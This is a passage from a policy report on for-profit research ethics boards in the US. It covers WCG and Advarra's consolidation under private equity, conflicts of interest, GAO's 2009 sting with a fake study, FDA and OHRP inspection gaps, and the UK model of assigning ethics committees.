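WCG earns fees for the first review of a protocol, for the review of each investigator, and for later reviews of both. A trial with many sites that runs for several years therefore brings in much more than a small, short one. The company says it competes partly on price, and it warned investors that big clients' purchasing departments may ask for discounts. It reported keeping 99% of its clients in 2020, excluding very small ones. Those clients may have stayed because they were happy with the service or because they had few good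 alternatives.

Finally, the companies sell much more than ethics review. In 2020 almost half of WCG's revenue came from a division that helps sponsors choose hospitals, recruit patients and check trial data. Its 25 largest clients bought an average of more than four services each. About 2,000 research institutions used its IRBNet software to manage their studies, so some universities may pay WCG for software while running boards that compete with it.

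Advarra has expanded in the same direction. CPP Investments (2022), one of its owners, described Advarra's software as linking drug companies, researchers and academic medical centres. In April 2026 WCG agreed to buy a company that applies artificial intelligence to trial contracts (The Contract Network, 2026). Contract negotiations can delay a trial longer than ethics review does, so a company whose selling point is speed has good reason to enter that business.

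### Why did investors buy ethics boards?

A private equity firm buys companies, often with borrowed money, tries to make them more valuable, and later sells them. Independent boards attracted these firms because the boards had become profitable. WCG's ethical review division, which also sells some software, took in $239.4 million in 2020. Its direct costs, such as staff pay and board members' fees, were $45.1 million. That left 81% of revenue, compared with 45% in the company's other division.

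WCG as a whole still lost $95.3 million that year, mainly because of its buyout. The new owners had financed the purchase partly with loans, which raised the company's interest costs, and accounting rules required it to write down part of the purchase price each year.

Private equity owners also bought smaller boards and merged them. Buying a board brings in its clients, whose studies the larger company can move onto its own systems. A trade publication dates the start of this consolidation to about 2007. By the time GAO reported in 2023, WCG and Advarra had together absorbed 17 formerly separate boards.

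| | WCG | Advarra |
|---|---|---|
| **Formed by the merger of** | Western and Copernicus (2012) | Chesapeake and Schulman (2017) |
| **Boards combined, including those two** | 6 | 11 |
| **Most recent known change of control** | January 2020, for $3.2 billion | Announced June 2022, for around $5 billion |
| **Known investors** | Leonard Green, Arsenal, Novo Holdings, GIC | Blackstone, CPP Investments, Genstar, Linden |

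Arsenal Capital Partners backed WCG from the start. Leonard Green & Partners' *Investments Will Further Extend WCG's Growth Journey* (2019) announced that Leonard Green would lead a new group of investors and that Arsenal would stay on. The group included Novo Holdings, the investment company that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. WCG's prospectus also lists GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, as a main shareholder. WCG planned to sell shares to the public in 2021 but withdrew the offer that October.

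Advarra has changed hands more often. Genstar Capital bought it from Linden Capital Partners in 2019, praising its "rapid turn-around times", according to MergerLinks (2019), a database of company deals. Advarra bought two rival boards in 2020: IRB Company in April, with a promise to integrate its studies within weeks (MergerLinks, 2020), and IntegReview in November (MergerLinks). In June 2022 Blackstone and CPP Investments, which manages money for Canada's national pension plan, agreed to take a majority stake. They did not publish the price, which Axios (2022) confirmed was around $5 billion. Genstar, Linden and Advarra's managers kept shares, according to the announcement reprinted by PE Insights.

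Neither company's main owners appear to have changed as of late 2026. Mergr's *Advarra Overview* still listed Advarra's four investors in January. WCG's ownership is less certain because a private company does not have to publish its shareholders, but there is no sign of a sale since 2020. In June, WCG hired a new chief financial officer who had worked at both public companies and private equity-backed ones (WCG, 2026).

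### The senators' inquiry

In November 2019, the month WCG's new investors announced their deal, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Sherrod Brown and Bernie Sanders began investigating two of the largest for-profit boards. They asked companies including WCG whether conflicts of interest could weaken the boards' protection of volunteers. In June 2020 the senators asked GAO to examine commercial boards, including the effects of consolidation, which led to GAO's 2023 report.

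WCG warned investors that the report might lead to policies that hurt its business. It also pointed out that two earlier federal investigations of commercial boards, in 1998 and 2008, had not changed any laws or regulations.

When GAO's report came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren called its findings "alarming". In her office's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), she said that private equity had created boards "beholden to their clients". The phrase comes from GAO's report, where it describes the opinion of some experts, one outside organisation and one board. GAO had not tested whether that opinion was true. Some of the people GAO interviewed also saw benefits in private investment, such as better-trained staff and courses open to other boards' staff.

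GAO's four recommendations covered keeping more accurate records, planning inspections and measuring how well boards protect people, and none would limit mergers or private equity ownership.

### Did the single-board rules cause the concentration?

The rules could have helped the two companies in several ways. Single-board review gives one organisation nearly all the work on a trial, which favours organisations with the staff, software and contracts to handle many sites. Some university boards lack the capacity for this work or do not want it, as StrokeNet and Hu, Holl and Raval found. NIH grants can pay for an outside board instead. Two experts and two organisations told GAO that independent boards were more likely to win single-board work because they had more experience with multi-site studies.

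But the timing suggests that the single-board rules were not the main cause of the consolidation, which began around 2007. WCG formed in 2012, and Chesapeake and Schulman had bought six other boards before they merged in 2017. The rules took effect only in 2018 and 2020. Investors may have expected them, since HHS had raised the idea in 2011, but they already had a good reason to buy boards because industry trials were growing and the boards made money.

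The federal rules also cover too little of this research to explain most of the change. About 68% of the research in FDA's data from 2012 to 2021 involved products meant for sale, and independent boards reviewed a larger share of it than other boards did. Companies pay for most such trials, so the rules usually don't apply to them. Independent boards' share of all the research rose by 23 percentage points. If that rise had come entirely from the other 32%, independent boards would have had to take over almost three-quarters of that research. This check is rough because federal agencies fund some trials of commercial products, while many non-commercial studies have no federal money.

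The seven-point jump between 2020 and 2021 came just after the Common Rule requirement began, but also during the pandemic. WCG's revenue from ethical review rose 18% in 2020 and was 23% higher in the first quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The company attributed both increases mainly to COVID-19 studies.

The rules may have had a larger indirect effect. Once a university has signed a contract with an outside board and learned to work with it for federally funded studies, it can easily send that board its industry trials too. In 2021, about 46% of accredited organisations other than independent boards sent more than a tenth of their protocols to outside boards. But that figure includes reviews by other universities, and data from a single year cannot establish whether the rules increased it.

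When one independent board buys another, independent review becomes concentrated in fewer companies, but independent boards' share of all research stays the same. The single-board rules may have helped raise that share, while mergers largely explain why two companies ended up with 92% of independent review.

FDA's proposed rule could help the two companies more than existing rules have, because it would cover industry trials. Some hospitals still use their own boards for these trials. If those hospitals had to accept the sponsor's choice, many sponsors would probably pick WCG or Advarra, which they already know and which have contracts with most of the hospitals.

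## Do boards paid by their applicants review less carefully?

A board has a reason to be lenient if the sponsor that pays it can take the next trial elsewhere. At least one commercial board has approved a study that it should have rejected. But university boards have conflicts of interest too, and the few figures that cover both kinds of board measure their record-keeping more than how well they judge risk.

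### How payment could weaken a review

Three bioethicists, Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, took opposite sides on this question. Lemmens and Elliott argued that commercial boards have a conflict of interest built into their business. The full argument runs like this:

1. The sponsor chooses the board and pays its fee.
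2. If the board is too strict, the sponsor can use another one, for this study or the next.
3. Delay costs a drug company money, so it wants quick approval.
4. The sponsor can easily see how long a review took and whether the board approved the study, but not how careful the review was.
5. Boards therefore win business by being fast and agreeable, and lose it by being strict.

Sponsors of industry trials usually choose and pay the board, and commercial boards advertise their speed. Emanuel, who defended these boards, agreed that nobody had a validated measure of review quality. GAO found the same 17 years later. Nine of the 11 boards it interviewed collected data on their own performance, but mostly on measures such as the number of reviews, turnaround times, customer satisfaction and regulatory compliance.

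It is less certain that these conditions make boards lenient, because sponsors also have reasons to want a careful review. An injured volunteer may sue, and the FDA can refuse data from trials that a disqualified board reviewed. Lemmens and Elliott thought lawsuits were too weak a threat because they were rare, usually ended in secret settlements, and cost little compared with the profit from selling a drug sooner. They did not discuss the risk of losing the trial data, which might worry a company more.

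Their examples of bad boards also fit the argument poorly, because those boards had personal ties to the people they reviewed, which is a more serious problem than having them as clients. One company tested drugs on undocumented immigrants in a converted Miami motel, and the wife of one of its vice presidents owned a board that approved some of its trials. The owner of another research clinic founded a board whose members included his business partner and his lawyer.

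### Is profit the problem?

Emanuel replied that for-profit status is a tax category, not a measure of quality. University boards review their own colleagues' work, and many charge companies similar fees. He pointed out that the government had suspended research at several universities, including Johns Hopkins and Duke, and that half of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation were for-profit boards. The FDA had sent hundreds of warning letters to boards at non-profit institutions, but only one to a for-profit board.

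Comparing the number of warning letters means little unless we know how many boards of each kind there were. Independent boards made up 2% of all boards in 2021. If their share was about the same in 2006, they would have received only a few letters even if they broke the rules as often as other boards.

Emanuel also wrote that OHRP had called on Western Institutional Review Board (WIRB), a large commercial board that later became part of WCG, to re-review studies at universities where OHRP had suspended research. He took this as a sign that OHRP trusted the board. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) report in *Research Ethics Boards* that they asked OHRP's director, who replied that the office had never asked WIRB to re-review studies for any institution. Emanuel had also written that OHRP had never suspended a for-profit board. The director confirmed this, but added that it had never suspended a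 non-profit board either. OHRP regulates institutions, so its record is not evidence of which kind of board is better.

Shamoo and Woeckner also listed researchers convicted of fraud whose studies WIRB had overseen. This is weak evidence, as are the deaths at universities that Emanuel mentioned. A board that oversees thousands of researchers will probably oversee some dishonest ones, however careful it is.

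Emanuel was right that tax status is a poor guide to quality, but a board's dependence on clients could still affect its reviews. A non-profit board that competes for sponsors' fees has much the same incentive to please applicants as a commercial one, and a for-profit board would have less of that incentive if someone else assigned its studies. The distinction between tax status and dependence on clients matters more now that university boards can charge for single-board review.

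### GAO's fake surgical gel

In 2008 GAO investigators tried to get a dangerous study past real boards. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that they had invented a device company, a researcher and a gel that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. The gel matched several of FDA's published examples of high-risk devices. The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, which they had picked because the initial paperwork looked less demanding than other boards'.

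| Board | What it asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | A simpler consent form and other minor edits | Approved the study unanimously |
| Second board | Results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | GAO withdrew because it could not answer the board's questions |
| Third board | A diagram of the surgical cuts, and details of when and where the procedures would happen | Voted to reject the study, according to a member; GAO withdrew |

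An employee of the second board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third said it was the riskiest he had seen at that board. But none of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged CV or medical licence.

*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012) is the record of a March 2009 hearing on the test. The committee had requested the investigation after learning that Copernicus, another commercial board that later joined WCG, had let an antibiotic study continue without examining reports of fraud.

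Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said the plan was to pour a litre of the gel into each woman's abdomen. The protocol did not specify what 97.5% of the gel was made of. Coast's lead reviewer told the other members that it was probably very safe, but nobody asked for the supporting data. The fake company claimed that FDA had already cleared the gel. One doctor on the board questioned this claim, but nobody checked it. The board's chair voted for the study without reading the whole protocol.

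Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified that the board had done what the regulations required and had fallen for a fraud. FDA's representative said that a real study of such a risky device would also have needed FDA's permission. That requirement is a safeguard, but it depends on the sponsor applying, and GAO's fake company had claimed that it did not need permission.

FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) reported that Coast had agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to stop enrolment in existing ones. Coast was overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators, and FDA had no specific knowledge that any of these studies lacked adequate protection. Coast announced the same month that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal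 sting*.

Choosing a careless board can hurt sponsors, as it did when Coast's clients suddenly could not enroll anyone new. But Coast had been attracting business until then, and Stupak put its revenue for the previous year at $9.3 million. This risk can push sponsors towards careful boards only if they can tell which boards are careless, and it took an undercover investigation to expose Coast.

### What can a test of three boards show?

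GAO's test proves that a dangerous study could get past an established commercial board, but not how often this happens. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one failure out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). But GAO chose boards with light paperwork, so they may have been less careful than most. None of the three was accredited, while all the major independent boards were by the time of GAO's 2023 report.

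The test also included no university boards, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. The head of the accrediting body told Relias Media that some institutional boards could have made the same mistake. Goldman and Katz's 1982 experiment with university boards supports that claim.

The chief executive of Chesapeake, a rival board that later became part of Advarra, called Coast "one bad apple". Chesapeake was taking over some of Coast's studies, so he had reason to defend the rest of the industry. Even one bad board can matter a great deal when applicants choose who reviews them. Kutz told the hearing that he believed a real company could have ignored the two boards that criticized the proposal and relied on Coast's approval.

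### Do applicants look for lenient boards?

GAO also tested the demand for easy reviews by setting up a fake board, with a three-legged dog called Trooper as its president. The board's advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" and flexibility to suit customers' needs. Five real companies made inquiries, and a sixth submitted documents to add one of its clinics to an ongoing trial involving invasive surgery. According to Stupak, a research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted them.

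That company apparently did little to find out who would protect its patients. But a company can want a cheap, quick review without wanting a lenient one, and GAO never learned how many companies saw the advertisements and ignored them.

Board shopping in the strict sense means looking for an easier approval, often after an unwelcome response. In 2002 FDA considered making researchers tell a board about earlier boards' decisions. It received 55 comments and dropped the idea in January 2006, concluding that shopping either did not happen or was too uncommon to justify a rule. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, objected that most of the comments came from the industry. FDA's representative told the 2009 hearing that companies also have legitimate reasons to approach several boards, such as getting a study running sooner.

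Other evidence suggests that some shopping does happen:

- Coast sent GAO's fake company a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". The small print invited applicants to try Coast and another board at the same time.
- GAO's first emails to the three boards stated openly that the company was shopping for a board.
- Dueber testified that shopping was a problem and that boards needed a shared database of submissions.
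- One university board member had heard a colleague in a multi-site trial predict that private boards would accept a design that the university's board would not. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, reports this from the same 46 interviews as the study of central boards.

None of this shows how common board shopping is. FDA's lack of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare, because a sponsor that dropped a strict board did not have to tell the next one. Measuring it would require matching submissions across boards and checking whether another board approved studies that the first had criticised, with the problem still unfixed.

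### Can a company shield its reviewers from its business?

Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), members of a Canadian commercial board, defended its independence in *Research Ethics Boards*, a letter about the 2006 debate. They explained that the company's owners and business staff did not sit on the board and could not vote. The company paid outside experts for the time they spent reviewing, and the experts had no share in its profits. The board members asked why the same expert's work should count as ethical when unpaid and unethical when paid.

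Lemmens and Elliott replied that this board had approved a Montreal trial of an immune-suppressing drug in which several participants caught tuberculosis. Critics, including Lemmens, had faulted the board for not requiring basic tuberculosis screening. The case raises doubts about the board's review, but it does not show that money influenced it.

Many American boards have similar firewalls. Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed bar people who run the business from serving on the board. Other measures include banning members from owning shares in the company, keeping sales staff out of meetings, and preventing investors from seeing which studies the board reviews. Some boards also separate reviewers from colleagues who sell other services to the same clients, which matters for a company like WCG that earns much of its revenue from those services. Some experts told GAO that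 there is no evidence yet that these practices make decisions more ethical or participants safer.

Coast claimed to have a firewall too. Dueber testified that its reviewers were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. But a year earlier, the FDA had sent Coast a warning letter after finding that a previous chief executive had intervened in the review process. He had assigned an expedited review to someone with only a high school education.

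A working firewall can stop a salesperson from pressing a reviewer to approve a study, but the company still decides whom to appoint, whom to keep, how many staff to hire and how quickly members must vote. It could influence votes without giving any instructions, by keeping the members who are quick and agreeable and replacing the others.

### Conflicts at universities

Universities gain prestige and access to new drugs, as well as grant money, when research goes ahead. One person at a university board told Klitzman that drug companies send more studies to institutions that approve them quickly, so "faster turn-around pays off". He thought this was fine as long as the quality of review did not suffer, and a commercial board would say the same.

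An institution's own board also faces pressure from personal loyalty, which an outside board mostly avoids. One co-chair said the mood was like a locker room when a researcher came to explain his study, and wondered whether the board was as strict with friends as a regional board would be. At another institution, a junior doctor was reviewing studies by faculty in his own department. His board had told him he could step aside because his criticism might make him unpopular with them, but he continued.

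A university's interests can also block good research. Researchers at one institution wanted to study whether its lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its higher-paid ones. The administration stopped the study, citing the confidentiality of employees' health records. The person who described this to Klitzman pointed out that the results could have embarrassed the university.

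Some board members also break the rule against reviewing studies in which they have a stake. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which 25% of those who reported a conflict had voted on the protocol concerned, and 32% had not always left the room during the discussion. The survey did not cover commercial boards, so it cannot show whether they follow the rule better.

These conflicts weaken the case for preferring university boards, but as Lemmens and Elliott pointed out, commercial boards still have a conflict of their own. A university reviewer may not want to offend a colleague, while a commercial reviewer usually doesn't know the researcher but may work for a company that fears losing a large client. Under local review, a professor who disliked the university board's decision usually had no other board to turn to, so the board could be strict without losing business.

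### Do the two kinds of board perform differently?

FDA inspection results allow a rough comparison. Of 1,599 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, 4% overall ended in the most serious finding, which leads to regulatory action. The rate was 7% for independent boards and 10% for boards that belong to private bodies such as research foundations.

This is a warning sign, but it does not establish that independent boards review less carefully. Only 68 inspections ended in the most serious finding, so a few cases could considerably change a small group's percentage. FDA also does not pick boards at random. It considers past problems and the number of studies a board reviews, and it conducts some inspections in response to complaints. The most common serious violations it found were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which do not directly measure how well a board judges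 the studies it reviews.

OHRP's inspection results are even less informative. It completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. But about half of its routine inspections at other institutions between 2010 and 2021 had also found violations by the institution's own board.

Approval rates can mislead too. At the Coast hearing, Representative Edward Markey counted 356 studies in the company's records, all approved, with one dissent among 2,492 votes. Dueber disputed the figures and said that internal audits had overturned some approvals. Even if Markey's figures were right, a careful board might also approve almost every study, because it can send a study back until the researchers have fixed it. The changes a board demands are therefore better evidence of how carefully it reviews than its final votes.

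The evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. Hill (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, wrote that a local board had found obvious errors in consent forms already approved by central or for-profit boards, including eight-point type in a study of elderly people. The ventilation trial's consent forms showed that local boards also miss errors. Hill blamed the boards' size more than their profits, arguing that one board could hardly monitor how researchers obtain consent all over the country. If Hill is right, a large non-profit board would have the same weakness.

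### Is a fast board a careless one?

A board can be fast without reading less carefully. Suppose members of two boards spend the same number of hours on each study, but one board meets every four weeks and the other every week. If studies arrive at random times, they wait an average of 14 days for a meeting at the first board and 3.5 days at the second. If each study has to return to the next meeting after changes, the weekly board saves another 21 days.

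That is close to the reported gap of about three weeks between university and independent boards, so meeting schedules could explain most of the difference. They would explain less of it if one member can confirm the changes without another meeting.

Coast's members typically voted within 48 hours of receiving a study. That is long enough to read a protocol properly, but the chair had not done so. Noncommercial boards can rush reviews too. In 1996, when independent boards played a much smaller part, GAO reported that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review.

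Three kinds of data would help to tell efficient boards from careless ones:

- **Working time and waiting time.** Boards could record how many hours members spend reading and discussing a study, separately from the days it spends in a queue.
- **The changes boards require.** Researchers could compare similar studies at different boards and separate changes that make participants safer from changes to wording.
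- **Missed problems.** A second panel could re-examine approved studies without knowing which board had approved them, and count the serious flaws.

Researchers could also repeat GAO's experiment on a larger scale by sending fake studies with planted dangers to both kinds of board. Suppose university boards would catch 80% of these dangers and independent boards 65%. The researchers would need about 138 reviews by each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 19 organisations run independent boards, so each would have to review about seven fake studies. The total would need to be larger than this, because reviews by the same board are likely to be similar.

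An average across those 19 organisations could also be misleading, because WCG and Advarra do most of the independent review of drug research. Separate results for these two companies would be more useful.

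## What could keep boards from competing on leniency?

A board funded by applicants' fees has less reason to be lenient if it is likely to lose more from carelessness than it gains. Federal inspections could create that risk, but they are rare and mostly check paperwork. Other proposals are meant to change what a board gains by pleasing applicants, or what an applicant gains by looking for a more lenient board.

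### How often does anyone inspect a board?

Dividing the country's 2,300 or so boards by FDA's average of 133 inspections a year gives one inspection every 17 years. That is too pessimistic, because FDA does not oversee every board and many organisations run several. GAO also counted the organisations that each agency oversees, which gives a fairer average:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with boards under its oversight | 1,042 | 1,641 |
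| Inspections a year | 133 of all kinds | 3 or 4 routine ones |
| Average interval | About 8 years | About 410 to 550 years |

OHRP also investigates complaints, and its inspections are more thorough than FDA's. It sends a team of eight to ten people, who read the files on 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings. FDA's inspectors look at three studies at most.

The average time between inspections can mislead because the agencies do not choose boards at random. FDA's selection tool gives a lot of weight to the number of studies a board reviews. Suppose FDA oversaw 1,000 organisations and inspected the 200 largest every two years. That would take 100 of its 133 inspections a year, and the other 800 organisations would each wait about 24 years between inspections. The average would still be 7.5 years.

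According to GAO, FDA found in 2024 that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Relative to the amount of research they reviewed, other boards were therefore selected at least 19 times as often.

Bad data may be part of the reason. The agencies rely on boards to report how many studies they review, and 96 organisations entered the same number for every board they ran. One organisation with eight boards reported its total for each of them, which overstated its reviews eightfold.

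FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, but this may change little. Only about 19 organisations run independent boards, so the plan requires about four inspections a year. FDA does roughly 100 routine inspections a year, and a 5% share for independent boards would already be five.

Reading more files at each inspection might help more. If a board had reviewed 5% of its studies badly, a random sample of three files would include at least one of those studies 14% of the time, and a sample of 40 would include at least one 87% of the time.

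Penalties are rare as well. From 2010 to 2021, FDA restricted the work of eight boards and OHRP restricted none. Coast's closure shows that getting caught can ruin a board, but a careless board that keeps its minutes in order has little reason to expect to be caught.

Inspectors can examine a board's judgement when they choose to. When OHRP investigated a 22-site trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, it found that the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that did not mention a possibly higher risk of death for babies who got less oxygen. But OHRP opened the investigation in 2011, about two years after the trial ended. It then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks a consent form must describe, and had still not finished that guidance in January 2023.

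### What accreditation examines

A board can also seek voluntary accreditation from the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, the only active accreditor in the field. The applicant first compares its own policies with the association's standards, which draw partly on the federal rules. Peers from other organisations then visit, read the policies and interview staff to check whether staff understand them. The first accreditation costs between $13,000 and $91,000, depending on how many studies the board oversees, followed by an annual fee. About 200 US organisations are accredited, roughly one in nine of those that run boards.

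Some of the experts GAO interviewed called accreditation the hallmark of quality. Others pointed out that accreditation visits do not include auditing a board's meetings or decisions, or talking to research participants. Federal officials said there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's reviews.

Accreditation gives boards a reason to write good policies and train their staff. It does little to stop them from competing on leniency, because all the major independent boards already have it, so sponsors cannot use it to tell careful boards from lenient ones. SACHRP (2023) warned that if every board had to be accredited, many smaller ones would probably close, such as those at colleges without a medical school. Some of their studies would presumably go to the large commercial boards.

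### Why nobody measures protection

Inspectors and accreditors concentrate on procedures partly because there is no accepted way to measure whether boards' reviews protect participants. GAO's central finding was that neither FDA nor OHRP had assessed this. The HHS inspector general had already called for work on such measures in 1998, and a presidential commission did so again in 2011.

The number of participants who get hurt is a poor measure of how well a board does its job. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, however careful it is. The sponsor, the researcher and the hospital also affect safety. When federal agencies were revising the Common Rule, they considered a national database of medical problems in studies, which OHRP thought could help compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would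 support general conclusions.

Researchers could instead test whether boards make good decisions. GAO lists several ways to do this, including audits of meetings by members of other boards, fake protocols with planted problems, and surveys of participants. Single-board review makes the surveys harder, because boards generally do not have contact details for people at outside sites. One institution's board told GAO that it surveyed participants in its own institution's studies, but not participants at the other sites it reviewed for.

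OHRP asked SACHRP for advice, and the committee replied in October 2023. For the short term, it recommended more money for the existing inspections, peer reviews and training. It also wanted HHS to bring in evaluation experts, develop common definitions and new tools, and fund research on how to measure effectiveness.

SACHRP admitted that its short-term measures were only proxies. It noted that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging risks and benefits, and tend to look for problems like missing minutes. So the committee's most immediate advice was to do more of what GAO had found insufficient. Its idea of judging whether a board is "reasonable" is more promising. Without deciding which of two defensible judgements is correct, an assessor could check whether the board explains its decisions, consults people with the right knowledge, and either follows its earlier decisions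 or gives a reason for departing from them.

Any measure of boards' performance can also distort their work. SACHRP compared this to schools that teach to a test. If FDA ranked boards by how many changes they demanded, for example, boards could improve their scores by rewording more consent forms.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, wants HHS to go further and write performance standards for weighing harms and benefits. Its policy brief, *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, describes current inspections as a box-checking exercise. Specific standards would leave less room for a lenient reading of the rules, so applicants would gain less by finding a lenient board. But the rules cover research ranging from gene therapy to questionnaires, and a standard precise enough to settle hard cases in one field might be wrong for another.

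A research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania notes that the burdens of ethics review are well studied but its benefits are not, so sponsors compare boards mainly on speed.

### What became of GAO's recommendations?

GAO last updated their status in November and December 2025:

| Recommendation | Status | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| OHRP should make boards' reported study numbers more accurate | Partially addressed | It had revised the form and instructions, which were awaiting approval |
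| OHRP should assess every year whether it inspects enough boards | Open | It was working on a new way to choose boards, but had lost staff |
| FDA should make the same yearly assessment | Partially addressed | GAO expected to close this after seeing FDA's written procedures |
| HHS should examine ways to measure boards' effectiveness and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented | It held meetings and took advice, but adopted no new measure |

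The last status is generous, because GAO accepted the consultations as meeting the intent of its recommendation. This is the only question GAO has officially closed, although it considered it the most neglected.

### Telling a board about earlier reviews

In 1998 the HHS inspector general recommended that sponsors and researchers tell a board about any earlier board's review of the same study. The inspector general's office had heard of a few who were unhappy with one board and switched to another without telling it about the first. The office did not object to second opinions, as long as the second board knew about the earlier review.

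FDA's attempt to turn this into a rule raised awkward questions, which FDA set out in 2002. Would applicants have to report only rejections, or also requests for major changes? Would a researcher have to report that a colleague's board had rejected the same protocol, if she knew about it? A board might also reject a sound study to protect itself, because a well-known university had rejected it. And FDA would struggle to catch anyone who didn't report an earlier review, since it would not know about that review.

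FDA withdrew the idea in 2006. It said that most commenters had little first-hand knowledge of board shopping, that many expected a rule to create work and delays, and that OHRP had no reason to think shopping happened regularly in HHS-funded research. But the lack of known cases was weak evidence that shopping was rare, because applicants could keep quiet about it.

In the earlier invented example, each board refuses 20% of dangerous studies and 5% of sound ones, so two boards judging independently both refuse 4% of dangerous studies and 0.25% of sound ones. If reading the first board's objections raised the second board's chance of refusing to 60% for a dangerous study and 20% for a sound one, both would refuse 12% of dangerous studies, but also 1% of sound ones.

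Disclosure therefore makes switching boards after a refusal less useful. But it has no effect on a sponsor that picks an agreeable board first, or on one that accepts a strict board's decision and takes its next trial elsewhere, and the strict board loses business in both cases.

The United Kingdom already requires applicants to disclose earlier rejections. Under the UK Health Departments Research Ethics Service's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Ethics Committees* (2025), an applicant who resubmits a rejected study must include the rejection letter and explain how the new version answers the objections. The applicant may go to a different committee, but its staff can look up the earlier documents on a shared system. This largely solves the enforcement problem that worried FDA. American boards would have to build such a system, and rival companies would have to put their records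 in it.

### Publishing decisions

UK committees also publish a summary of every study they review, with the outcome of the review, according to the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026). The closest American equivalent is a much narrower rule in the revised Common Rule, which requires researchers to post one approved consent form from each federally funded clinical trial. The form shows what participants read, but not what the board changed or worried about.

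If boards published their decisions, leniency could damage a board's reputation, because hospitals deciding whether to rely on it, journalists and researchers could all look at its record. But publishing only final decisions could increase competition on leniency. Sponsors could compare approval rates to find an easy approval, even though those rates are a poor guide to how careful a board is.

A more useful record would include the changes the board required and its reasons. That record would be harder to produce, because boards do not generally have to write down why they approved a study, and companies would want to keep parts of their protocols secret. The board would also still depend for its income on the sponsors who read the record.

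### Non-profit boards

In 2020, Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Stephen Rosenfeld, then the chair of SACHRP, proposed a nonprofit board that would be separate from research institutions, as commercial boards are. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, Fernandez Lynch's employer, the board would review enough studies to be efficient, treat reviewing as a full-time professional job, and spend any surplus on better reviews.

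An independent non-profit board would face no pressure from investors wanting a quick return or from a university hoping to win a research grant. However, if it competed for fees, it would still have to please applicants. A grant or endowment could make it less dependent on those fees, but it would also need to win enough hospital contracts to catch up with WCG and Advarra.

The proposal's best feature may be its plan to use the board as a "laboratory" that could try different ways of reviewing the same kinds of study and publish the results. FDA and OHRP lack this information, and a commercial board has little reason to give it to rivals.

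### Assigning the board: the British approach

Boards can compete on leniency only if applicants can choose their board and the board gains from being chosen. Some American networks remove the choice, as StrokeNet and the National Cancer Institute do for many of their trials. The United Kingdom leaves applicants some choice but has removed most of what a board gains from being chosen.

Public bodies appoint the members of British research ethics committees, who are volunteers and receive only expenses. The committees charge no application fee. With a few exceptions, only one committee reviews each study, wherever in the country it takes place. One exception is that some studies involving adults who cannot consent for themselves need separate approval in Scotland. Adding another National Health Service (NHS) hospital to a study does not require a new ethical review, although the hospital must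 still confirm that it can run the study.

To apply, a researcher answers questions about the study on a national booking website, which narrows the list to suitable committees. The service has marked some committees as having expertise in particular kinds of research, such as studies of children, prisoners or medical devices. This would help with a problem reported by American children's hospitals, that some single boards have little experience of research on children. The Health Research Authority, which runs the committees in England, explains in *Online Booking Service* that the website offers a slot at a suitable committee, but applicants can choose if several qualify. Only low-risk studies that qualify for a shorter review must take the next available meeting.

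An applicant could use this freedom to look for a lenient committee. But a committee known to be strict loses no income when applicants avoid it, and its members may welcome the lighter workload.

An applicant who thinks a committee was wrong can appeal by asking for a second committee to review the unchanged application. An official picks the second committee, which sees the first one's objections but does not have to agree with them. If it approves the study, its decision replaces the first. If it refuses, the applicant cannot appeal again but can still submit a revised version. After three reviews of the same project, the service can stop accepting applications from someone who is making no real attempt to fix the problems.

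British committees are also reasonably fast. From January to March 2026, the median review took 30 days for commercial studies and 27 for others, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*. Both are slower than the three weeks that two American independent boards reported to GAO, but faster than the 44-day average for full review at American university boards. The comparison is rough because the British figures may include quick reviews of low-risk studies, and they exclude the time applicants take to answer a committee's questions.

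As in the United States, ethical review is only part of the wait. Most NHS studies need a wider approval that includes the ethics review, and in the same three months that approval took a median of 78 days for commercial studies and 71 for others (Health Research Authority, *HRA and HCRW Approval*). Only 49% of studies then opened to participants within 60 days of approval, against a target of 90%, according to October 2025 data in the UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators*.

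There is less evidence on consistency. Each study gets one opinion for the whole country, so its sites work under the same terms, and all committee members take the same basic training. But the service's headline performance figures cover speed, volume and applicants' satisfaction, not whether two committees would reach the same decision. Appeals could provide some evidence, because two committees judge an identical application. The service could publish how often the second committee disagrees with the first, though this would cover only refused studies whose applicants thought an appeal could succeed.

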